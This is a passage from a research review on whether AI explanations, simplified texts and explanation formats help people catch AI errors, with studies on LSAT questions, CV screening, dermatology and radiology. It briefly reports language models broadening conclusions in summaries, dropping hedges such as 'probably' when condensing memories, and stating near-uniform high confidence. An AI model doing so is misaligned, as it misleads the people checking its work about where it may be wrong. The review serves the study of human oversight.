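These results do not prove that every kind of explanation improves discrimination. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if all of these were independent, each d′ in the table would have a standard error of about 0.18, and the gap of 0.41 between traces and bare answers would be only about 1.6 times its standard error. Judgments by the same person are not independent. The bare-answer group may also have been guessing.

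The published tests also don't test whether traces or one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers relative to the bare answer, because they compare each group only with the two-sided group. Four of the eight questions were the same for all participants, which should have allowed a cleaner comparison, since different groups would be judging identical answers. But the published results pool those four with the questions that varied.

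Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful but only 56.5% of the traces, although the traces came from the model that had produced the answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%).

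By the reported rates, about 56% of the traces rated unhelpful accompanied wrong answers, compared with about 45% of those rated helpful. Digressions or expressions of doubt in a trace may therefore warn the reader, and a rewrite that makes every answer sound equally orderly would remove that warning. The evidence is weak because a difference this size could easily arise by chance. Participants also rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

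### Arguments on both sides

The two-sided explanations had the lowest false acceptance rate in the study. People also accepted more of the right answers, and c, which measures their overall tendency to accept or reject answers, was almost the same as with bare answers. If that pattern is real, the two-sided explanations did not simply make people more suspicious.

It is plausible that seeing the case against an answer helps readers catch errors. An explanation that argues only for a wrong answer must contain an error, but readers have to find it themselves. Adding the case against the answer can show them where it is. When the answer is right, there is no real flaw to point out. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the objections were that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or forget a factor of one half. A careful reader could notice that these were possible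 mistakes and that the solution contained neither.

Whether the objections help depends on the model that writes them. If it can't find the flaw in a wrong answer, it may give the same vague warnings it gives for right ones, and the reader gains nothing. It could also invent a convincing flaw in a correct answer. The study does not report how often the objections identified the real error, which would be the most useful thing to know before relying on the method.

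The statistical support is mixed. In a model that allows for differences between people and questions, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided arguments as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). Overall accuracy was also significantly higher with two-sided arguments than with bare answers (p = 0.032). These were the only two significant results among twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and simpler calculations of the same two differences give intervals that include zero. People accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided arguments than with bare answers (46.9% compared with 54.2%), but this difference was not significant in either analysis.

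The evidence that two-sided arguments work better than one-sided ones is promising but fragile, and the evidence that they work better than the full trace is weaker still. Accuracy was nearly identical in the two-sided and full-trace groups, at 60.4% and 60.5%. People accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, when they saw the trace than when they saw two-sided arguments. Which format is better depends on how harmful a missed error is.

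Knowledge of the subject may also matter. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the bare answer, 51.2% with one-sided arguments, and between 56% and 59% with the other three displays. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was highest with the bare answer, at 80.0%, and only a little above 60% with traces and two-sided arguments. A person who already knows the answer needs no explanation and could be misled by one. But these figures are only suggestive, because they split about 200 judgments per group into three.

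### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer. Two used visual puzzles, each with a three-by-three grid of shapes missing one panel and eight options for filling it. The other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with four options each.

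In the smallest experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, so this design could understate the effect of an explanation shown together with the AI's answer.

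A larger experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student with AI help saw six right answers and four wrong ones. Students who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of the right answers and recovered from 16.2% of the wrong ones (13 of 80). Students who saw the AI's probability for each of the eight options agreed with 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones (30 of 80).

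The gap in recovery is large, but it fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The conditions also differed in more than the display. The explained answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and the answers with probabilities came from a specialised image network. The researchers selected puzzles for each condition so that both had the same number of errors, but the two groups were still catching different models' mistakes, and some mistakes may have been easier to see.

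Students without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so the low figure for explanations may partly reflect people who noticed an error but couldn't correct it. A list of probabilities gives them a second candidate to consider, while an explanation of one panel does not. Explanations were associated with slightly higher overall accuracy than the bare answer, 57.0% against 53.5%.

On the LSAT questions the result was quite different. Again each group had 20 students, and six of the ten AI answers were right.

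| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Error recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations improved both columns, whereas a shift in bias would have moved them in opposite directions. The rates also give a lower bound on discrimination. Anyone who recovered from an error must have rejected the AI's answer, so students with these explanations accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, and their d′ was at least 1.17. To match that d′, students with bare answers would have had to reject about 80% of the wrong answers, even though they replaced only 27.5% of all wrong answers with the right one. That is possible but seems unlikely.

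This is the clearest sign in these studies that an explanation can help people catch errors. The explanations may have helped partly because they covered all four options. The prompt asked the model for one or two sentences on how each option related to the argument, so a student could compare the chosen option with the other three. Fok and Weld similarly conjectured that showing the paths to all three exits of a maze would help more than showing only the chosen one. A fluent defence of a single option might have had a different effect.

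The result needs replication. The test reported for differences in recovery has exactly the same value as the one for accuracy, which suggests that one was copied, so the recovery result may lack a valid test. The experiment used only ten questions, and all the errors came from four of them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle and LSAT experiments differed in model, explanation quality and the usefulness of the probabilities, as well as in task type. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Words may suit verbal problems better than visual ones, but these experiments can't separate that effect from the other differences.

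The first version of the paper emphasised a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations increase users' confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. The revised version drops that emphasis and concludes that no one form of support was best. The change is justified, because students' trust was not obviously misplaced in either of the larger experiments. In both, the display with the highest accuracy among those that students rated also received the highest trust ratings. That display showed probabilities for the puzzles and the model's explanations for the LSAT questions.

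### When acceptance shifts and when discrimination improves

People's acceptance of answers shifts most clearly when they treat something as confirmation even though it appears equally often with right and wrong answers. In the car study, agreement between two verdicts was designed to be equally common in both cases. The importance scores in the dropout study may have been similarly uninformative in practice for inexperienced readers, because a list of factors can make a wrong prediction seem about as plausible as a right one. More of this material makes an answer look better supported but doesn't help anyone judge it.

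Readers seem to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the text contains a difference between the two that they can recognise. A comment on every option let LSAT students compare the AI's choice with the alternatives. The exam study suggests the same, since its participants had almost no basis for judging a bare answer, and even an imperfect argument gave them something to examine. Format alone does not determine the effect, since prose helped with the LSAT questions but apparently did little for the visual puzzles.

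An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones and still lead them to accept more wrong ones. In the exam study, arguments for the answer raised d′, at least in the raw figures, but they also raised the false acceptance rate because people became readier to accept answers. Among 100 right and 100 wrong answers, those arguments led people to accept about 14 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. They would be worth adding unless accepting a wrong answer were more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the AI were right 80% of the time, that threshold would rise to about 14 times.

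That calculation favours explanations for everyday questions, but it is less reassuring for an overseer whose main job is to stop rare, serious errors. Even with the best displays, people missed many errors. With two-sided arguments, they still accepted 47% of the wrong exam answers. With the explanations that worked well on the LSAT questions, students failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

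## Experiments with simplified texts and simplified explanations

Psychologists have studied the effects of simplifying an explanation, as opposed to adding one, mostly with popular science texts. Their main finding is the *easiness effect*, in which people who read an easy text about a scientific question tend to agree with it more than people who read a difficult one. Readers of the easy text also tend to trust their own judgment of it more and feel less need to ask an expert.

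*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reported all three results from two experiments with lay readers. The texts argued for causal claims about medical issues. According to a later paper by the same group, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), the difficult versions contained many technical terms, which the easy versions replaced with familiar words. The underlying question was equally complex in both, so an easy text did not make its reader any better qualified to judge the claim.

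The effect also appeared with real journalism. Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, compared popular articles about medical research with articles for expert audiences. According to Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 German participants each read four articles to advise an imaginary friend on questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles, felt more confident about them and were less likely to want to consult an expert. But a tabloid and a medical news service differ in much more than vocabulary, so this comparison isolates the effect of simpler language less well than the first one.

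Salzmann and colleagues (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, tested simplified explanations in video. They showed 179 university students four animations, each about two minutes long and presenting a real psychology study. One group heard the scientific abstracts and the other heard plain-language summaries. The students gave all their ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Plain-language summary | Scientific abstract | Difference significant? |
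|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 | Yes (g = 0.67) |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | Yes (partial η² = 0.072) |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | Yes (partial η² = 0.028) |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | No (partial η² = 0.010) |

The g of 0.67 means the groups differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that the type of summary accounts for, after removing the other effects in the analysis. By the usual conventions, the effect on trust was medium and the effect on confidence was small.

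About half the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it. The video made no significant difference to any of the ratings. The researchers note that it was short and non-interactive, and that students watching at home may not have paid much attention.

Salzmann and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as a risk of overconfidence, but they did not test how well the students could evaluate a study. The students who heard plain summaries may really have been slightly better able to judge. Their average confidence was still below the midpoint of the scale.

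### Agreement and missed errors

These experiments mostly measure agreement and confidence, so they do not by themselves show that readers of easy texts miss more errors. If every claim the participants read is true, more agreement is an improvement.

Some of the studies used untrue claims, including the 2012 experiments, whose claims were fictional. In *Watch Out*, Scharrer, Pape and Stadtler (2022) gave 41 laypeople invented health claims in easy or difficult wording, with or without a warning that independent fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings made readers more sceptical, but easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones. This is the best evidence among these studies that simple wording can make a falsehood more persuasive. However, because the study included no true claims for comparison, it cannot show whether easy wording made readers more ready to agree in general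 or less able to tell true from false. Laypeople also cannot easily find the mistake in an invented medical mechanism, however it is worded.

The 2021 study comes closer to comparing true claims with false ones, although it was designed to test whether easy wording still matters when readers already have an opinion. Its 43 students strongly believed that humans are causing climate change. Each read four texts that attributed climate change to different causes, two human (methane emissions or deforestation) and two natural (changes in solar activity or in the Earth's orbit). The researchers varied the wording of the supporting argument but kept the claim simple in every version.

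Averaged over all four claims, students agreed more after reading easy texts than difficult ones (4.40 against 3.87 out of 7, partial η² = 0.15). They also trusted their own judgment more (3.95 against 3.28, partial η² = 0.15) and had less wish to consult an expert (4.28 against 4.63, partial η² = 0.14). But easy wording raised agreement only for the claims that fitted the students' beliefs. It had no significant effect on agreement with the claims about the Sun and the orbit, which are false as explanations of current warming. The difference in effect between the two pairs of claims narrowly missed significance for agreement (p = 0.066) but was significant for the author's credibility (p = 0.003).

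In that experiment, easy wording did not increase agreement with the false claims, and the gap in agreement between true and false claims seems to have widened. The students could recognise the false claims because they already held a firm view. A checker often has no firm view, or has one that favours the error. The charity manager probably hopes that her reading programme works, so she would find "pupils gained nine points" both easy to read and welcome. The 2021 study included no claims that were both welcome and false, which would be the more worrying combination.

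Simple wording can also help readers notice when a text conflicts with what they know. The 2021 paper cites an experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael in which people read about political policies. Simple language raised their ratings of policies they favoured and lowered their ratings of policies they opposed, possibly because they could more easily tell which policies they were reading about.

The easiness effect may also be less reliable than the early studies suggested. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, tested 1,192 people, more than six times as many as Salzmann and colleagues, and could not reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding jargon. Less jargon did make the author seem more honest and well-meaning. Each participant read only one text, so the choice of text may have affected the result, but a large, general effect should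 have appeared in a sample that size.

### Jargon can hide a gap

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants, using both complete explanations and deliberately flawed ones, and varied the wording. The flawed explanations were circular, merely restating that one thing leads to another. For example, some sweets give off sparks when crushed, and the circular explanation in plain words was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A version with jargon mentioned colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves but explained no more.

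Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction with them by 0.68 rating points, and replacing plain words with jargon raised it by 0.40. For complete explanations, adding jargon had no significant effect (−0.08), and replacing plain words with jargon lowered satisfaction by 0.39. In both cases, jargon narrowed the gap between complete and circular explanations by nearly 0.8 points. A further experiment with 1,014 people, which tested both types together, produced a similar result.

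Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even when the words were invented, such as "dryholysis", so it did not work by informing readers. Readers noticed the gap in a circular explanation written in plain words, but assumed that technical terms filled it. When Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with circular explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points.

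This result is compatible with the easiness effect. In the 2012 and 2021 experiments, the easy and difficult texts made the same argument, and the 2021 texts described a full mechanism. Cruz and Lombrozo also found that replacing plain words with jargon makes a full explanation less satisfying. The difference appears when the explanation is defective. Plain wording helped in that case, which is the one that matters for catching errors.

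The evidence is limited because participants rated how satisfying the explanations were and did not accept or reject anything. Also, a circular explanation is empty rather than wrong, and readers can easily see that it is empty once the jargon is removed. A false reason stated in plain language would not be obvious in the same way.

### Simpler explanations of AI advice

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in personnel selection with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They checked 16 two-page CVs against a list of criteria and judged each applicant suitable or unsuitable. Half the applicants were suitable. Some participants worked alone, while the others received advice that was right for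 a randomly chosen 75% of the CVs.

The first two experiments compared advice labelled as human with advice labelled as AI. The next two added explanations as heatmaps, which coloured the words in a CV according to their importance to the AI. Heatmaps did not significantly help people reject wrong advice, whether they had 60 seconds per CV or unlimited time. Some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming, so the researchers designed a simpler explanation for Experiment 2c.

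That experiment had 320 students. The simpler explanation showed one bar for each selection criterion, green if the applicant met the criterion fully and red if not. An applicant was suitable only if every bar reached 100%. The researchers expected this to make some errors obvious at a glance, because an "unsuitable" verdict would contradict a full row of green bars.

Overall accuracy was 72.0% without advice, 72.6% with unexplained advice and 74.3% with explained advice, and these differences were not significant. Among the 208 students who received advice, accuracy was 76.9% when the advice was right and 63.0% when it was wrong, which is nine points below the accuracy of people who had no advice. Since the decision was yes or no, 63.0% is also the students' error detection rate.

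The published regression also gives the effect of the bars separately for right and wrong advice:

| Effect of adding the bars | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct decision | 1.12 times as high | 1.07 times as high |
| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Confidence in one's own decision (1 to 7) | −0.04 | +0.34 |

Neither change in the odds was statistically significant, but the changes in the ratings differed significantly between right and wrong advice. Cecil and colleagues think this suggests that simpler explanations may make wrong advice easier to detect. They think people who spotted an error felt surer about overruling the advice.

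The bars may have made errors easier to spot, but people's decisions do not support this. They should then have rejected more wrong advice, and the estimated gain was tiny. The experiment could have missed a real effect, since the 95% interval for the odds runs from about a fifth lower to almost 50% higher. But the extra confidence could equally have come from people who followed the wrong advice and found the tidy bars reassuring. In the first experiment, people who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as people who followed right advice. Separate confidence figures for people who followed the wrong advice in Experiment 2c and people who overruled it would help settle the question.

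The comparison between simple and complex explanations is also indirect, because heatmaps and bars appeared in different experiments with different participants. Accuracy with explained advice was almost the same in all three experiments, at 74.4% and 73.6% with heatmaps and 74.3% with bars. Cecil and colleagues suggest tailoring explanations to the user as a next step, but their experiments did not test this.

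In the maze studies, by contrast, an easier format did help people reject wrong suggestions, but it left nothing out.

### What language models leave out

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation. In the charity's case, "the 140 pupils who finished last year gained nine points on average" would become "the programme raises pupils' scores", and then "the charity should expand the programme".

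Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. With a prompt to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by expert human writers.

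The models differed widely. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their conclusions were, and several newer models did worse than older ones. The least random setting reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not describe current systems. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some may have been.

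Two papers from 2026 point to related losses. *Manufactured Confidence* examines AI systems that condense their notes into a stored memory. Several different models tend to drop words such as "probably" and "reportedly" when they condense, so hearsay that someone is an administrator can be stored as fact. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reviews earlier findings that models favour decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. One study it cites found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that holds more widely, some readers lose information about uncertainty when they most need it.

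Readers may well prefer a simplified text even when it is less precise. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), people with scientific training favoured a model's simplified text for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But the simplifications sometimes lost precision by replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with generic phrases. "NP-hard" describes problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Replacing it with "difficult" would remove a reader's reason to doubt a claim to have solved such a problem quickly and exactly.

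### Why a missing qualification matters to a checker

A qualification often marks where an answer could be wrong. If a manager reads that pupils gained nine points "among the pupils who finished", she can see that some did not finish and ask how many left and why. She would have no reason to ask if the writer had left out the qualification.

Some invented numbers show how removing caveats affects discrimination. Suppose a model attaches a caveat to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and a checker with no other information rejects every answer that has one. She catches 60% of the errors and accepts 80% of the right answers, which gives a d′ of 1.09. If a rewrite then removes all the caveats, her d′ falls to zero. She can still reject more answers, but she can't tell which ones are wrong. If she doesn't know about the rewriting, she may also take the lack of a caveat as a good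 sign and accept everything.

Caveats help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and a model's stated confidence is of little use if it hardly varies. In another study cited by *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

A simplified explanation has to leave something out, and a long list of qualifications can make the important one easy to miss. The model that made the mistake is poorly suited to choose which qualifications to keep, because it may not have identified deleting 60 pupils as important.

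## Experiments with lay readers and professionals

An explanation that suits one reader can be useless to another. Readers also differ in what they already know, so an expert may notice a flaw that a lay reader could not. Researchers have studied both differences in medical diagnosis, but rarely separately.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

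### Lay people judging moles

Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. An image-recognition model gave a verdict and its confidence. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw a heatmap of the regions that influenced it, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation.

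GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the explanations but did not make the diagnoses. It received the first model's verdict, right or wrong, and had to explain it to a lay person as briefly as possible. It also had to follow the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border, which the participants had just learned in a tutorial. The explanations were therefore post-hoc, simplified and matched to their audience.

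The table gives the change in accuracy after AI help, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing the verdict alone, adding a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the verdict was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right 83% of the time. At those rates, explanations would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

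Acceptance bias can explain nearly all of this. Before getting any help, participants judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly. If that rate was the same whether the AI was right or wrong, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.91 with the bare verdict and 0.92 with written explanations, while the response criterion (c) fell from −0.33 to −0.50. The photographs the AI got wrong may have been harder for people too, but allowing for that lowers both values of d′ and leaves them almost equal. The explanations apparently made lay people more willing to believe the AI without changing how well they could tell when it was wrong.

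There is reasonable evidence that written explanations made people follow the AI more. Following it more closely should raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong, and a test of that combined pattern is significant (p = 0.032). Neither the extra benefit from right verdicts (p = 0.183) nor the extra harm from wrong ones (p = 0.108) is significant by itself. The size of the harm is uncertain because each person saw only two wrong verdicts, and its 95% interval runs from 13.7 points more harm to 1.3 points less.

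According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely cited signs that were absent. More often they cited features that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case the AI mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. Abnormal moles can be asymmetrical too, so asymmetry does little to separate the two diagnoses, like the word "patients" in the biography study. But a reader who checks the photograph may well agree that the mole is asymmetrical, and so become surer of the wrong diagnosis.

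Even poor explanations were persuasive. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how well it supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation had low ratings, lay people gained about 9 points more from text than from similar photographs, and about 11 points more than from heatmaps.

The averages also combine two kinds of mistakes that AI help affected differently. Before seeing the AI's verdict, participants often mistook ordinary moles for cancer. AI help mostly prevented these false alarms. It raised accuracy on ordinary moles by 11 points but on melanomas by only half a point, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The figures for wrong verdicts combine false alarms with missed melanomas, although missing a melanoma is much worse than having a harmless mole examined.

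### Physicians on a harder task

The physicians saw photographs of many skin conditions and listed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. GPT-4V again wrote the explanations, this time for a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's verdict alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the verdict alone to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation. It is therefore weak evidence that explanations hinder experts, although *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report by Zewe, states that clinicians did best with the prediction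 alone. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two gains for the published version and also describes the difference as not significant.

Wrong verdicts changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about two points in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. But the change in accuracy is a poor test of this, and it doesn't show how often physicians detected the AI's errors. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not have dropped by 21 points, as lay readers' did, unless they were unusually good at these particular cases. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also count as unaffected.

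The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who appeared to defer to the AI more. But the researchers classed people as "deferential" if they were wrong on every case where the AI was wrong, and anyone who is bad at the task can meet that definition. Someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time without looking at the AI's answer. Lower skill could therefore make students look more deferential even if they trusted the AI no more than physicians did. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5%).

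Written explanations seem to have helped physicians tell which diagnoses to doubt. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. For lay people, explanations of wrong verdicts weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

Xu, quoted by Zewe, explains the contrast by saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person can use the "exact same explanation" to form an opinion in the first place. This is plausible, but the lay people and the physicians did not receive the same explanations. The wording, the photographs and the task all differed between the two groups, and any of these could have contributed to the contrast.

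### Deciding before or after seeing the AI

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's verdict. Some participants made their own diagnosis, then saw the verdict and decided again. The others saw the verdict from the start and reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen.

Final accuracy was almost the same whether people decided alone first or saw the verdict first. The difference was half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and neither was significant. If people anchor on the first answer they see, deciding alone first should protect them. The result does not rule out some protection, because most of the verdicts were right and a benefit limited to the wrong ones would barely change overall accuracy.

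The share of deferential people is more informative here than in the comparison of students with physicians, because random assignment should have made the groups about equally skilled. Seeing the AI first raised that share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for other differences. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share rose by 19 percentage points. However, each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of three or four people.

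The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, similarly presents thinking for oneself first as the key to catching AI errors. The results lean in that direction but are too weak to support such firm statements.

Deciding first may also make advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier randomised trial that gave general practitioners diagnostic suggestions at different times. The suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little benefit afterwards.

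The two sets of results are compatible if people who have committed to a diagnosis are less likely to change their minds, whether the AI is right or wrong. That would be a change in acceptance bias. It would be useful where missed errors do serious harm, but people would also lose much of a good AI's help. Deciding first could also improve discrimination by giving people an independent opinion to compare with the AI's, but only if they can form one. The charity manager cannot work out the pupils' average gain in her head, but she could write down beforehand how large a gain would surprise her.

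### A format that clinicians already use

Spitzer and colleagues varied the explanation within a single profession. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and asked them to diagnose each case in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The *standard output* gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The *differential diagnosis* ranked the five most likely conditions, with a short justification for each. The *chain of thought* reasoned step by step towards a single diagnosis.

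Doctors routinely use differential diagnosis, partly to avoid settling on an answer too early. The ranked list was therefore the format closest to the radiologists' habits, but they also followed wrong advice most often when they used it.

| | AI's first answer right | Accuracy gain over no AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
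| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. With the chain of thought, there is only one figure because every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation.

The chain of thought led to the most accurate diagnoses, 7.2 points ahead of the standard output and 9.7 ahead of the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The comparison with the ranked list fits this conclusion, but the comparison with the standard output does not. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the chain of thought as with the standard output, which gave almost no explanation, but they followed a larger share of the right advice.

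The formats also differed in the accuracy of the advice, because asking GPT-4 for a different kind of explanation changed its answers. Its main diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the chain of thought, 15 with the standard output and 13 with the ranked list. The chain of thought's one extra right answer over the standard output could add nearly five percentage points to readers' accuracy if they otherwise behaved the same way, which is more than half of its lead.

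Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. After they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct diagnosis with the chain of thought were still about 1.7 times those with the standard output and 2.8 times those with the ranked list. When they instead kept only the cases on which all formats were right or all were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the standard output, and the chain of thought had no significant advantage. They note that this second method excludes cases where the support made a larger difference. The high accuracy also suggests that the AI was right on most of the remaining cases, which therefore provide little evidence of how people handle its errors.

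Neither correction accounts for some errors being harder to spot than others. The ranked list began with a wrong diagnosis in seven cases, and in three of them the right diagnosis was second. These three may have been close calls, where a radiologist could reasonably have preferred the first diagnosis whatever the format. But the right diagnosis was also on the screen, which should have made it easier to choose.

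The researchers suspect that a list of five conditions looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. That might explain why the ranked list did badly here, while comments on every option seemed to help students with LSAT questions. The four LSAT options always included the right answer, so a careful reader could find it by comparing them. GPT-4's list left out the right diagnosis in four of the 20 cases, and in those cases doctors could not find it by comparing the listed conditions.

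Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so asking which they preferred would not have identified the format that led them to follow wrong advice most often.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, matched the content of explanations to the way specialists think. Their system justified each diagnosis with features that dermatologists use, such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", and outlined where each one appeared. It learned these features from 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated. By one measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the system's reasons overlapped with a clinician's by 0.27 on average, close to the 0.28 overlap between two clinicians' reasons for the same image.

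The study's 116 clinicians judged whether images showed melanomas or ordinary moles, first alone, then with bare AI verdicts, and finally with explanations. Their average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the bare verdicts. It was 73.2% with the explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often (79.5% of the time, up from 77.1%).

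When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The increase was not significant (95% interval, −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points). Some of these clinicians would have made the same mistake unaided, so not all of the agreement was overreliance. Still, these figures are a reason not to assume that medical training protects people from wrong advice.

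The clinicians had already given their own reasons for each image, so the researchers could measure how closely each AI explanation matched its reader's reasoning. When clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI more if its reasons resembled theirs, but the correlation was tiny (0.087). There was no such correlation when they saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. This is direct evidence that matching a reader's reasoning can increase trust, though the analysis does not show whether it makes errors harder to catch.

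Some extra trust may be justified, since two people who reach the same conclusion for the same reasons are often right. But a system that learned its reasons from dermatologists may make the same mistakes they do. If so, its agreement is weaker confirmation than a second opinion based on different reasons.

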